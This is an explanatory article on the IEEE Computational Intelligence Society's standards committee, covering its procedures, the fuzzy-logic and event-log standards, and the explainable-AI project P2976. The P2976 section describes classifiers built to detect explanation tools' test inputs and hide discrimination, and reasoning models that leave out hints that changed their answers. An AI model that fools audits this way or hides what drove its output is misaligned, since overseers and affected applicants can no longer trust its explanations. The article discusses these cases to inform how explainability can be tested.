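# The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Standards Committee and its standards

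## How the committee sponsors a standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an international professional association for people in electrical engineering, computing and related fields. IEEE Region 8's *R8 Committee Reference Sheet* (2025) lists 39 specialist societies and 8 councils. One society, the Computational Intelligence Society (CIS), is for people who work on neural networks, fuzzy systems (which reason with degrees of truth instead of only true and false) and evolutionary computation (which searches for solutions by imitating natural selection). CIS dates from 2002 and took its present name in 2004, according to Di Stefano's *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society*.

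The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) authorizes, ballots, approves and publishes IEEE standards, but volunteers draft them, not its staff. A standards committee, usually one inside an IEEE society, "sponsors" each project. In IEEE usage, sponsoring a standard means taking responsibility for it from the proposal to the upkeep of the published text, and does not imply funding.

In IEEE SA's December 2025 list of society liaisons, CIS has one standards committee, CIS/SC. The committee has sponsored two published standards, both from 2016: IEEE 1855, a language for fuzzy logic systems, and IEEE 1849, a format for event logs, which are records of the steps in a running process.

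### Who decides what

Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, all work on a standard must belong to a project that the IEEE SA Standards Board has approved, and each project must have a standards committee responsible for it. CIS/SC follows the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society's *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development*, which IEEE SA accepted on 29 June 2023. The document is an IEEE SA template to which CIS added its own provisions, such as who appoints the chair.

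The committee decides whether to put a proposed project forward. It creates and disbands working groups, assigns projects to them, and asks the Board to extend or withdraw projects. It also decides when a draft may go to ballot, but the review before the ballot may cover only procedure, so committee members cannot hold a draft back because they think it is technically weak.

Content belongs to the working group, the volunteers who draft the standard. They settle the definitive text and answer the objections to it.

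Under the *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual*, only the Standards Board can open a project or give a standard its final approval. It alone can also move a project from one committee to another, transfer a standard to inactive status, or order a remedy when one party dominates a project. IEEE SA's Board of Governors appoints the Standards Board's 18 to 26 voting members, and a standard needs the votes of at least 75% of those present. The Standards Board certifies the procedure. Technical decisions stay at or below the level of the standards committee, and the Standards Board hears no appeals against them. Procedural complaints go first to the working group, then to CIS/SC, and only then to the Standards Board.

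Under these rules, no body above the working group is responsible for judging whether a CIS draft is good engineering. The people who vote and comment in the ballot have to do that, so it matters a good deal who they are.

### The committee and its officers

The CIS President appoints the chair of CIS/SC with the agreement of the society's executive committee, and the chair appoints at least a vice chair and a secretary. The society's Administrative Committee (AdCom) elects the President. At a meeting in Maastricht in June 2026, it elected Tan Kay Chen of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) as President-Elect for 2027, according to PolyU's *Prof. TAN Kay Chen Elected as 2027 President-Elect* (2026). Ordinary members of the standards committee therefore have no vote on who leads it. They can remove any officer except the chair by a two-thirds vote, subject to the society's agreement.

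Officers serve one-year terms, with at most two consecutive terms in the same office, though they may stay on until a successor takes over. A project can run for four years, so a long one will normally outlast the tenure of the chair who started it. People who move between offices provide some continuity. *IEEE 1855™* (Acampora, Di Stefano and Vitiello, 2016) introduced the society's first standard when Acampora was chair of the committee and the other two were vice chairs. Di Stefano was chair by 2022, and Vitiello chairs the working group for P2976, the open project on explainable AI, according to IEEE SA's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The committee's chair in 2025 was Xi Chen of the State Grid Corporation of China, according to the IEEE Circuits and Systems Society's online profile, *Xi Chen*. If that was Chen's first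 year, the term limit allows one more.

CIS/SC has no funding and no treasurer. It charges no meeting fees, may hold all its meetings online, and lets anyone with an interest attend. Its own officers and the officers of its working groups can vote regardless of attendance. Anyone else gains a vote by attending two of the last five meetings, and keeps it by maintaining that attendance and taking part in two of the last five committee ballots. The people who lead the projects therefore also vote on the committee that supervises those projects. This may be hard to avoid in a small specialist field, but it makes the committee a less independent check than its place in the hierarchy suggests.

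In February 2022 the society set out a plan in IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2022) to bring this work closer to industry. The plan called for a standards strategy that would use the society's technical expertise "while being demand-driven". The committee was to report to the society's industry and government side, which would identify industry's needs, and to keep a secondary, "dotted" line to the technical committees. The 2023 rules contain no such reporting line, but they include demand among four factors to consider when judging a proposed project: its potential market impact and feasibility, its relation to existing standards, whether it has identified leaders and participants, and whether it fits the committee's scope.

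### From proposal to published standard

A project usually begins with a study group, a temporary subgroup that examines whether a standard is worth developing. If it is, the group drafts a Project Authorization Request (PAR), which fixes the project's title, scope, purpose and expiry date. Where individuals take part in their own right, anyone present may vote on the draft PAR. The group has six months from its first meeting to submit a PAR to the Standards Board and have a project number assigned. The committee may extend this period once, by six months, and must then stop formal work if the group has not submitted a PAR.

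The CIS AdCom must approve the PAR before the committee submits it. The request then goes to the New Standards Committee (NesCom), one of the Board's advisory committees. NesCom members typically start their review three to four weeks before a meeting, according to IEEE SA's *Introduction to New Standards Committee (NesCom) and the Process*. They post comments and preliminary votes online, and the sponsoring committee can reply. They check that the project falls within IEEE's field, that the right society is sponsoring it, and that interested parties can take part. NesCom can pass uncontroversial PARs in batches, but it only makes recommendations, and the Board decides whether to approve each project.

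The PAR also states what type of document the project will produce. IEEE SA distinguishes between the following:

- a standard, which sets mandatory requirements
- a recommended practice, which presents the procedures that IEEE prefers
- a guide, which suggests alternative approaches without clearly recommending one

IEEE counts all of these as "IEEE standards" in the broad sense, so a reader has to check the title to see whether a document requires anything. Any of them can also appear as a trial-use document, which lasts at most three years.

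A PAR lasts four years. If the draft is not ready by then, the committee can request an extension of one or more years. If it does not, the Board may withdraw the project administratively.

A working group drafts a standard under either the individual method or the entity method. Under the individual method, people take part based on their own qualifications and experience. They can join the working group without paying a membership fee, but its officers must belong to IEEE SA. Under the entity method, organizations such as companies, universities and government agencies take part. They must be members of IEEE SA to vote, and their representatives may act on instructions. A project needs at least three voting members to remain valid. Under either method, the committee's chair appoints the first chair of a new working group.

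When the draft is ready and the procedural review is complete, IEEE SA invites interested people to form a balloting group. Members of IEEE SA may join, and so may others who pay a fee for that ballot. The main conditions are in IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*:

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Size of the balloting group | Individual method: should have at least 10 members; entity method: must have at least 5 |
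| Balance | No interest category (such as producer, user or academic) may exceed one-third of the group |
| Return | At least 75% of the group must send in a ballot |
| Abstentions | Fewer than 30% of returned ballots |
| Approval | At least 75% of "approve" votes and reasoned "do not approve" votes combined |

The first ballot lasts at least 30 days, and the working group may keep it open for up to 60 more if too few ballots have come back. A 60-day public review starts on the same day and lets people outside the group comment but not vote. A vote against the draft without a comment does not count against the approval rate. The working group, or a subgroup of it, must consider every comment and explain why it rejects or alters any of them. If it makes substantive changes, or if reasoned objections remain, the draft goes back to the balloters for a "recirculation" of at least ten days, during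 which they may change their votes.

The ballot results, with any unresolved objections, then go to the Standards Review Committee (RevCom). Its members check that the process followed the rules and advise the Board, which takes the final vote. After that, IEEE SA edits and publishes the text.

A standard must complete a revision within ten years of publication to stay active, according to IEEE SA's *Maintenance of IEEE Standards FAQs*. Otherwise, IEEE SA marks it "inactive-reserved" and keeps it for historical reference. Under the maintenance clause of the *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the Board considers this change at the start of the calendar year after the ten years end, and the standard stays active until the Board acts. A revision follows the same steps as a new standard and opens the whole document to objection, including the parts that nobody proposed to change. For a limited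 addition, the committee can sponsor an amendment instead.

### The revision of IEEE 1849

The most recent CIS/SC standard to go through these steps is the revision of IEEE 1849, which defines the eXtensible Event Stream (XES) format. The revision was meant to add more XES extensions, which are sets of attributes with agreed meanings, to those in the 2016 text. The PAR, IEEE SA's *Standard for eXtensible Event Stream (XES)* (2022), gives the date of the request, and *The IEEE XES Standard for Process Mining*, by Wynn, van der Aalst and colleagues, gives the other details.

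| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| PAR request | 6 February 2022 |
| PAR approval | 24 March 2022 |
| First meeting of the working group | 8 June 2022 |
| Draft to IEEE SA for editorial review | 26 October 2022 |
| Start of the ballot | January 2023 |
| End of the ballot | 21 March 2023 |
| Submission to RevCom | 22 March 2023 |
| RevCom's recommendation | 15 May 2023 |
| Board approval | 4 June 2023 |
| Publication | 8 September 2023 |

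Elsewhere, the same article gives the publication date as 9 September. The process took less than eighteen months from the approval of the PAR. The working group had planned for a ballot in June 2024 and submission to RevCom in January 2025, so it finished almost two years early. It had the advantage of starting from a text that software makers already used. The Board approved the revised standard in June 2023 and so would consider moving it to inactive status at the beginning of 2034.

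The working group had 14 members. All 13 voters in the ballot approved the draft, and there were no comments. This easily met IEEE's requirement for consensus, which the *Standards Board Bylaws* define as substantial agreement among the affected interest categories, meaning "much more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity". The definition sets no minimum number of people, and the ballot rules set a low one. In a group of ten, a draft would meet every voting threshold with five approvals, one reasoned objection, two abstentions and two members not voting.

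If the 13 voters made up the whole balloting group, the balance rule allowed no more than four of them in any interest category, so they must have come from at least four categories. But individuals choose their own category, and the rule does not require a spread of countries or any particular number of users, or bar working group members from voting. Wynn and colleagues name the 14 drafters but not the 13 voters, so their account does not show how many people were in both groups.

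Dominance occurs when a person, organization or interest category uses superior strength or representation to deny other views a fair hearing. A standards committee that suspects dominance must tell the Board, and the default remedy is to merge the votes of everyone affiliated with the dominating party into one. This guards against a company outnumbering other participants with its own employees. It does little about a ballot that few people join, and there is no sign that anyone suspected dominance here.

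So the vote is good evidence that nobody who signed up had an objection they thought worth writing down, but the use of XES in software is better evidence of wide support. Wynn and colleagues list ten process mining tools that support XES, including products from competing companies, and report that most such tools agree on its core concepts. They are not neutral, since three of the four led the working group and the fourth is Di Stefano, but anyone can check which tools read the format.

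The article also mentions that the IEEE Task Force on Process Mining, which promotes the standard, surveyed 289 practitioners, researchers, vendors and users online. One need that emerged was a richer notion of event data, for cases where one event concerns several objects. The Task Force took that up in a separate draft data model, and the 13 balloters voted only on whether to approve the existing format with some new XES extensions.

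## The two published standards: fuzzy systems and event logs

Both of the standards that CIS/SC has published are interoperability standards. Each specifies a written format and what it means, so that one program can read what another has produced. Neither sets requirements for the quality or safety of what the file describes. For example, a file can fully comply with IEEE 1855 and still describe a controller that switches a fan off when the room gets hot.

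Both standards use XML, a text format in which named tags mark each piece of data. An XML schema lists the tags and values that a file may contain, so software can check a file before using it. The committee once planned an XML schema for P2976 too.

### Fuzzy sets, rules and inference

In ordinary set theory, a temperature either belongs to the set "warm" or does not. A fuzzy set instead gives each temperature a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Suppose that the designer of a fan controller defines "warm" as a triangle that starts at 20 °C, peaks at 25 °C and ends at 30 °C, and "hot" as a line that rises from 0 at 25 °C to 1 at 35 °C. At 27 °C, the degrees are:

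- warm: (30 − 27) / (30 − 25) = 0.6
- hot: (27 − 25) / (35 − 25) = 0.2

These are not probabilities, and they need not add up to 1. The designer then writes two rules: if the temperature is warm, run the fan at 50%; if it is hot, run it at 100%. At 27 °C both rules apply, each to the degree that its condition holds. Inference is the step that combines them into one answer, here by a weighted average:

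(0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 100) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 62.5%

Between 25 °C and 30 °C the fan speeds up gradually from 50% to 100%. Below 20 °C neither rule applies, and the system returns a default value that the designer can set.

This is a simple Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) system, one of four types that IEEE 1855 covers. Soto-Hidalgo, Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *JFML*, describe how they differ:

- In a Mamdani system, the output is also a fuzzy set, such as "fast". The system merges the outputs of all the rules and converts the result into one number, for instance by taking its center of gravity.
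- In a TSK system, each rule gives a constant or a linear function of the inputs. It can model complicated behavior with few rules, but people usually find those rules harder to interpret than Mamdani rules.
- A Tsukamoto system uses output sets whose membership only rises or only falls, so that each rule yields a single number.
- An AnYa system replaces terms such as "warm" in the conditions with "data clouds", which are groups of similar past samples.

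### How an FML file describes a system

IEEE 1855 defines the Fuzzy Markup Language (FML). The top-level element of an FML file is `fuzzySystem`. It contains a `knowledgeBase`, which holds the variables and their terms, and one or more rule bases. In the fan example, the input variable would look like this:

```xml
<fuzzyVariable name="temperature" scale="Celsius"
    domainleft="0.0" domainright="40.0" type="input">
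  <fuzzyTerm name="warm" complement="false">
    <triangularShape param1="20.0" param2="25.0" param3="30.0"/>
  </fuzzyTerm>
  <fuzzyTerm name="hot" complement="false">
    <rightLinearShape param1="25.0" param2="35.0"/>
  </fuzzyTerm>
</fuzzyVariable>
```

The fan speed would be a `tskVariable` with two constant terms, 50 and 100. The two rules would go in a `tskRuleBase`. Each `rule` has an `antecedent` for the "if" part and a `consequent` for the "then" part, according to Lee, Wang and colleagues (2017) in *FML-based Dynamic Assessment Agent for Human-Machine Cooperative System on Game of Go*.

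An FML file also records technical choices that affect the system's output. The standard offers seven ways to calculate "and", seven ways to calculate "or", and 14 shapes of membership function. Such details are easy to get wrong in a written description. Soto-Hidalgo and colleagues, for example, describe a program that works out a restaurant tip. Their prose gives the rule "IF food is rancid AND service is very poor", but their code and the program's output join the two conditions with "or". With the scores they enter, the "or" rule applies fully, whereas the "and" rule would apply only in part. A reader could reproduce their system by loading the file but not by following the prose.

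Designers can add features that the schema lacks, such as a new membership function, under names that begin with `custom_`. The standard therefore has two levels of conformance. A "strictly conforming" file uses only the schema and should work the same way on any platform. A "conforming" file may contain extensions, and the standard does not guarantee that other software can process them.

### From the 2011 proposal to software that uses FML

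Acampora and colleagues recount that Plamen Angelov, a former chair of the CIS Standards Committee, proposed the project in early 2011. The society's AdCom approved it in Cancún on 11 December 2011, and Acampora submitted the PAR two days later. According to IEEE SA's record of the standard, the Standards Board approved the PAR on 6 February 2012 and the finished standard on 29 January 2016. IEEE published the standard on 27 May 2016.

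The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had already defined the Fuzzy Control Language (FCL) in part 7 of IEC 61131, its standard for programmable controllers. According to the website of jFuzzyLogic, a library that reads FCL, each software library before FCL had its own way of defining membership functions and rules. FCL is for control problems, such as steering a robot along a wall, while FML also covers classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (estimating a number).

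The original justification for a second language survives as deleted text in IEEE SA's *P1855* (2021), the PAR for the revision. According to that text, designers often had to enter the same model by hand into several programs, and FCL, which was meant to solve this, had failed to, mainly because its concepts were not powerful enough. IEEE 1855 still includes a clause on compatibility with IEC 61131-7, the FCL standard, according to the table of contents in Intertek Inform's *IEEE Standard for Fuzzy Markup Language* (2016).

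A more powerful language helps only if software supports it. Soto-Hidalgo and colleagues examined 128 pieces of fuzzy software and found that only 8% followed any standard language. None supported IEEE 1855, two years after its publication, so they wrote JFML, an open-source Java library that does. It implements all four types of system and converts files to and from FCL and the format of Matlab, a commercial program for technical computing. In one test, they began a classifier in Matlab and completed it in JFML because Matlab's toolbox could not express two of the three rules. The library has since gained a Python version and a module for small devices such as the Arduino, according to JFML's *A Java Library for the IEEE Standard for Fuzzy Markup Language*.

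Lee and colleagues used FML to build a system that comments on games of Go. It took six inputs, including each player's estimated chance of winning, and produced comments such as "Black has a possible advantage". They tested it on five games from 2016 and 60 games played by Master, a version of Google's AlphaGo program. *PSO-based Fuzzy Markup Language for Student Learning Performance Evaluation and Educational Application* (2018) applies FML to assessing students.

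Much of this activity comes from people close to the standard. Acampora, who chairs the FML working group, co-wrote the JFML article and edited a book on FML with Lee and Wang. There is less evidence that other software makers support FML. In a review of fuzzy software, *FuzzyLogic.jl* (2023) describes jFuzzyLogic as one of the most advanced open-source libraries but notes that it does not read FML directly, so users would have to combine it with JFML. FML is therefore a working format with at least one complete implementation, but it has not become the common format for fuzzy software.

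### The unfinished revision of IEEE 1855

The Board approved a PAR for a revision, P1855, on 10 February 2021. The working group expected about 30 participants and planned to have a draft ready for ballot in March 2023 and submit it to RevCom that September.

The PAR gives only "significant technology changes" since 2016 as the reason. A StandICT.eu notice, *Revision of the IEEE 1855 standard on the Fuzzy Markup Language*, reports that the group was working on extensions for type-2 fuzzy systems and for learning. In a type-2 system the degree of membership is itself uncertain. For example, 27 °C might be warm to a degree somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, rather than exactly 0.6. The new PAR also removes the names of the four system types from the standard's scope, which leaves room for others.

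The group missed its dates. The PAR was due to expire at the end of 2025, and IEEE SA recorded that in October of that year NesCom recommended extending it to 31 December 2026. The Board evidently agreed, since IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Standard for Fuzzy Markup Language* still listed the PAR as active in June 2026. In late April 2026, the calendar of the IEEE P1855 Fuzzy Markup Language Working Group showed no upcoming meetings.

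The Board had not approved the revision by 17 September 2026. It does not appear in IEEE SA's lists of approvals for December 2025 or for February, March, May or June to September 2026. Unless the Board approves it by the end of the year, CIS/SC will need another PAR extension to keep the project open.

The ten-year rule adds pressure, because the 2016 edition turned ten in May 2026 and the Board can therefore consider moving it to inactive-reserved status at the start of 2027. Existing files and software would keep working, but researchers who wanted type-2 systems would still need custom extensions, for which the 2016 standard does not guarantee full interoperability.

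### Process mining and the structure of an XES log

IEEE 1849 serves a different field, process mining, which uses the records that software produces to work out how an organization's processes run in practice. The IEEE Task Force on Process Mining's *IEEE XES Standard* describes two of the field's main techniques. Process discovery builds a model of the process from the records alone. Conformance checking compares the records with an existing model, for instance to find payments that nobody approved.

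Analysts need to move these records from the system that produced them to the tools that analyze them. In XES, a log describes one process and contains traces. A trace describes one case, meaning one run of the process, and contains events. Logs, traces and events can all have attributes, such as a name or a time. The trace for a purchase order, PO-1042, might contain these events:

| `concept:name` | `time:timestamp` | `org:resource` |
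|---|---|---|
| Create order | 2 March, 09:10 | Ana |
| Approve order | 2 March, 14:25 | Ben |
| Receive goods | 9 March, 10:40 | Carla |
| Receive invoice | 11 March, 08:05 | Dev |
| Pay invoice | 25 March, 16:30 | Dev |

A tool can use this trace to calculate that the company took two weeks to pay the invoice. It can also flag that Dev both recorded the invoice and paid it, which many companies forbid.

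The column headings are attribute names from three XES extensions. The Concept extension, for example, defines `concept:name`, which gives the name of the process for a log, usually the case number for a trace, and the name of the activity for an event. Anyone can write an extension, for hospital data for instance, and the format treats all extensions equally. The 2023 edition added several to the standard, based on experience with the format.

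A classifier determines which events count as the same. If it uses only the activity name, all "Approve order" events in the log count as the same. If it uses the activity name and the person, an approval by Ana and one by Ben count as different events, and process discovery will produce a more detailed model from the same log.

### Who uses XES

The Task Force released an informal version of XES in 2010, and the format was already in use when IEEE published the standard six years later. According to Wynn and colleagues, the tools that support it include commercial products such as Celonis, Disco and Signavio, and the open-source programs ProM and PM4Py.

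They also searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for works that mention both "process mining" and "XES". They found 621 from the years 2010 to 2023, including 380 conference papers and 203 journal articles. Many papers in the field use public XES logs. By September 2023, four widely used ones had the following figures:

| Public log | Downloads | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| BPI Challenge 2017 | 6,500 | 73 |
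| BPI Challenge 2012 | 5,063 | 151 |
| Sepsis cases | 4,217 | 61 |
| Road traffic fines | 3,961 | 95 |

The BPI Challenges are competitions in which participants analyze real data from an organization. None of these figures measures use of the format exactly, because a paper can mention XES without using it, and people download a log because they want the data. Still, XES has made it routine for researchers to test their methods on the same logs, which lets them compare results directly.

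The figures provide less evidence about use in business. Wynn and colleagues count more than 40 companies that sell process mining software, but the ten tools they list as supporting the standard are only examples. They call on vendors to have their tools certified against the 2023 edition, which would assure customers that the tools import and export data accurately.

### When one event belongs to several cases

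The main criticism of XES is that its traces tie each event to one case, even though real events often concern several things at once. *Object-Centric Analysis of XES Event Logs* (2025) points out that whoever creates a log must choose a single kind of case.

Suppose a supplier sends one invoice for €900 to cover two orders, one for €500 and one for €400. If the analyst treats each order as a case, the event "Receive invoice" appears in both traces, and a tool that adds up the log will count two invoices, worth €1,800. If the analyst treats the invoice as the case, the events of both orders end up in one trace. The approval of the first order may then come just before the creation of the second, and process discovery may present this sequence as part of the process, although the two events are unrelated. Process miners call the first problem convergence and the second divergence.

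An XES extension could record the missing links, but Wynn and colleagues concede that this may make the format more complex. Participants in the Task Force's survey and a related workshop in 2021 wanted a more thorough change. According to the IEEE Task Force on Process Mining's *OCED Standard*, they asked for a new standard that would represent many-to-many relations between objects and events, let users express the concepts of their own field, and balance expressive power against simplicity.

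The Task Force is developing Object-Centric Event Data (OCED) as the successor to XES. In OCED, an event can refer to any number of objects, such as orders, invoices and deliveries. The €900 invoice would need only one "Receive invoice" event, linked to the invoice and both orders. An analyst could then follow either order, or the invoice, without rebuilding the log.

Fahland, Montali, Lebherz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)*, proposed a core model that underlies all the uses they knew of, leaving more specialized needs to conventions and extensions. The *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (2024) provides a usable format. *A Semantic Encoding of Object Centric Event Data* (2025) argues that OCED still needs a formal definition so that different tools interpret it consistently. In 2025 the Task Force was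 still working out a process for developing the official standard. The Board's approvals from December 2025 to September 2026 include no new PAR for an OCED project.

The Task Force credits XES with tremendous growth in process mining research, but says that no data exchange format has been adopted widely enough to be a de facto standard. Wynn and colleagues think the most significant contribution of XES is its data model, whose core concepts most tools share, rather than its XML format.

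The groups behind these views overlap. Van der Aalst and Lebherz, for example, worked on both the 2023 edition of XES and the OCED proposal. The Task Force is concerned that, even with XES, extracting data from business systems not designed for process mining is still laborious. Tools that can read each other's logs do little to reduce that work.

The claim about the data model holds up better. OCED keeps the event as its basic unit, but the claim has one large exception, which is that OCED replaces the single case with objects. *An object-centric core metamodel for IoT-enhanced event logs* (2025) describes this change as a generalization of the case. On that view, an XES log is an OCED log in which every event refers to exactly one object. Existing logs should therefore fit the new model, although conversion cannot recover unrecorded links between events and objects.

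## The explainable AI project and the newer projects

A requirements standard sets the conditions that a product must meet to carry a particular label. IEEE 1855 and IEEE 1849 set conditions only for files, which software can check. To check a label such as "explainable", someone has to examine the system itself, and the standard has to specify what to measure and what result is good enough.

P2976 is the committee's first attempt at a requirements standard for AI. It covers explainable AI (XAI), meaning AI whose results or workings people can understand.

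### P2976 from 2021 to 2026

The Standards Board approved the project on 10 February 2021. The original PAR, IEEE SA's *Standard for XAI* (2021), describes a standard that would set mandatory and optional requirements for recognizing an AI method, algorithm, application or system as explainable. The standard would also define two grades, "partially explainable" and "fully or strongly explainable", and provide XML schemas.

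The PAR's first purpose was to give developers a single method for classifying their products, whether these used rules, neural networks or other kinds of machine learning. Its second was to let developers export an AI system from one implementation and import it into another, much as FML does for fuzzy systems. The XML schema was to describe the requirements a system had to satisfy. Developers could have used it as a common form for declaring that they met a requirement, but software that checks a form cannot verify that the declaration is true.

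The committee justified the project by pointing to the many products that their makers called explainable and the lack of a standard for classifying them. It knew of related work, including a draft report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on four principles of explainable AI, but of no formal standard.

About 20 people were to take part. They planned to have a draft ready for ballot in January 2024 and to submit it to RevCom that July. AI Standards Hub's *Standard for XAI*, an entry in a British database of AI standards, still listed the project as "pre-draft" on 18 July 2024. Unlike the group that revised XES, the P2976 group had to write its standard from scratch.

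In October 2025 the committee asked NesCom for a modified PAR and a PAR extension. According to the minutes from IEEE SA (2025), the modified PAR passed in a batch of uncontested requests. NesCom voted on the PAR extension separately, which suggests that a member had commented or objected beforehand, but nobody opposed it at the meeting. Vitiello, the working group's chair, attended as a guest. The Board approved the modified PAR on 4 November.

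| | PAR of February 2021 | PAR of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | XAI "for Achieving Clarity and Interoperability of AI Systems Design" | "Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems" |
| Requirements for the label "explainable" | Yes | Yes |
| Partial and full grades | Yes | Yes |
| XML schemas | Yes | No |
| Deadline | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |

The wording of the rest of the scope is unchanged. The change removed the part most like the committee's earlier standards and left the harder part, deciding what counts as explainable.

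The working group has published little about how it will do that. Its home page, IEEE SA's *P2976 XAI*, still had the old title and scope in June 2026. Its document page, IEEE SA's *Resources*, has the PAR and IEEE's copyright and patent policies, but no draft. In late April 2026, the group's calendar showed no upcoming meetings. IEEE forbids using unapproved drafts to claim compliance, according to Electric Book Works' *Frontmatter of an IEEE draft standard*.

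### What a requirement would have to measure

Suppose that a lender is choosing between three systems for deciding on loan applications. One is a short list of rules, which the lender applies in order:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments last year, refuse.
2. If the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income, pass the application to a member of staff.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Every decision can be explained exactly by the rule that applied and any earlier rules that did not. Nobody needs to test whether the explanation matches the system, because the system consists of these rules. A list of 300 rules would be just as exact, but few people could use it to predict decisions, so a requirement would have to measure whether people can follow the rules. It could limit the number of rules or call for a test in which people predict the decision for new applicants.

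The requirement would also have to cover the rule's inputs. If the lender replaced "debts" with a risk score from another company's neural network, anyone could still read the rule, but the real reason for a decision would be in how the network calculated the score.

Alternatively, the lender could train a neural network on past loans and attach a tool that explains each decision afterwards. Many such tools vary the inputs, measure how the output changes, and assign each input a share of the result. Suppose the network estimates a 50% risk of default for an average applicant and 72% for Maria, and the tool attributes 20 of the 22 extra points to her missed payments and 2 to her debts. To test this, the lender can run her application again with an average number of missed payments. If the explanation is right, the estimate should drop to about 52%. If it only drops to 70%, the tool has probably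 misdescribed the network. The numbers need not match exactly, because inputs can interact, so a standard would have to set a tolerance.

The choice of test cases matters too. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how a developer could deceive two popular explanation tools. They built classifiers that discriminated on real data but behaved harmlessly when they detected the artificial inputs that the tools generate, so the tools gave harmless explanations for discriminatory decisions. Any required test would therefore have to measure fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation matches the network's behavior, on realistic cases that the developer has not picked.

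It would also have to specify what the label applies to. P2976 covers methods and algorithms as well as whole systems, so a vendor might seek the label for the tool, the network, or both together. The network alone is no easier to understand than it was before the lender attached the tool.

The last option is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it recommends a decision. The reasoning is easy to read, but it may omit what influenced the recommendation. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

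Newer models may do better or worse, but a standard could use the same method. For the lender, the "hint" might be the applicant's name. Suppose swapping names changes 40 of 1,000 recommendations, and the name appears in the model's reasoning for 10 of those 40. The disclosure rate is then 25%. Even a rate of 100% would cover only the factors someone thought to test, and the developer would have to repeat the test after each update.

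### The debate over a common threshold

The main argument for a common threshold is that buyers cannot compare claims without one. Developers can choose their own meaning of "explainable", and the committee argued in the 2021 PAR that developers are constrained by their products, customers and conflicting interests. With a threshold, a bank could ask for the label instead of assessing each vendor's evidence, and a vendor whose product failed the tests could not use the label. According to IEEE SA, the Computer Society's guide to explainable AI, IEEE 2894-2024, covers types of methods and how to evaluate them. However, a guide cannot require anyone to reach a given level.

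The opposing argument is that a system is explainable only to certain people for certain purposes. A loan applicant wants to know what to change to get approved. An auditor wants to know whether the lender treats men and women differently across thousands of decisions. An engineer wants to find the cause of an error. "You missed two payments" may be all the applicant needs, but it is nearly useless to the auditor.

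The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC took this approach in a technical specification on explainability published in September 2025. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* describes the specification as "stakeholder-focused". For example, end users and experts in a field may need visual, textual or example-based explanations to understand a decision.

A standard could accommodate both arguments by following NIST's four principles, which separate whether an explanation makes sense to its audience from whether it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. A common minimum is more plausible for accuracy, because accuracy doesn't depend on who reads the explanation. For understandability, the standard could require developers to name the audience and purpose and then test the explanation on people from that audience. The resulting label, such as "explainable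 to loan applicants", would be less convenient for marketing but more informative for buyers.

The two grades in P2976 are harder to justify, because they place every system on a single scale. The list of 300 rules is perfectly accurate but hard to understand, while the neural network's explanation tool may be easy to understand but only roughly accurate. Measurements alone cannot settle which deserves the higher grade. The working group will have to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for clarity, and the balloters will have to accept its decision.

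### What became of the video games vocabulary

In December 2022, P2976 was one of two new standards the committee was developing, according to a presentation by IEEE CIS (2022). The other was P2983, a vocabulary for video games. The Board had approved both on the same day, with the same planned dates and deadline.

Di Stefano chaired the P2983 working group. According to IEEE SA's *Standard for Video Games Vocabulary* (2021), the group aimed to define terms unambiguously so that people could apply AI and computational intelligence consistently in games. For example, game developers often use "AI" for hand-written rules that control an opponent, whereas a researcher may mean a program that learns to play. The group planned to draw its definitions from existing literature, common usage in citations, and consensus among those involved.

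Two other IEEE committees were already working on games. CIS/SC thought their scopes were different enough for it to go ahead alone, but hoped to sponsor standards jointly with them once the vocabulary was complete, in about 2024.

The vocabulary, P2983, missed its deadline, and IEEE SA included it in its December 2025 list of projects for administrative withdrawal. The Board's published decisions from that month do not mention the withdrawal, but they also leave out every other project on the list. Approvals that IEEE SA published in March 2026 and later that year show that two of those other projects, P1076 and P1415, needed new PARs, so the withdrawals seem to have taken effect. P2983 has not received a new PAR, so the project is almost certainly over.

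### Thirteen new projects in a year

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the Board approved at least 13 new CIS/SC projects. Four of them, which IEEE SA lists as active, show the range of subjects.

| Project | Subject | Type | PAR approval | Working group and chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3702 | Evaluating large language models for the power sector | Guide | 19 June 2025 | EELLMWG, Xi Chen |
| P3706 | Brain-inspired computing in power grids | Guide | 19 June 2025 | BCIS, Fei Zhou |
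| P3781 | Terminology of quantum AI | Standard | 4 November 2025 | TTQAI, Giovanni Acampora |
| P3982 | Evaluating vision-language models | Standard | 4 June 2026 | VLMs-Evaluation, Weidong Liu |

The agenda in IEEE SA's *NesCom* (2025) lists P3702 as a standard for "large models" in general. By the time the project was approved, it had been reduced to a guide that covers only language models, according to IEEE SA's *Guide for Evaluation Metrics and Methods for Large Language Models*. It will offer metrics and methods to people and companies that build applications for the electric power industry.

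The choice of test method can change the results considerably. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the power industry, tested public language models with more than 2,100 questions and answers from 94 experts. According to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*, accuracy on open-ended questions could fall below 50%. Multiple-choice questions can inflate a model's score, since guessing among four options yields 25% on average. A utility would learn more from the open-ended results, because an engineer who asks how to deal with a transformer fault has no list of possible answers to give the model.

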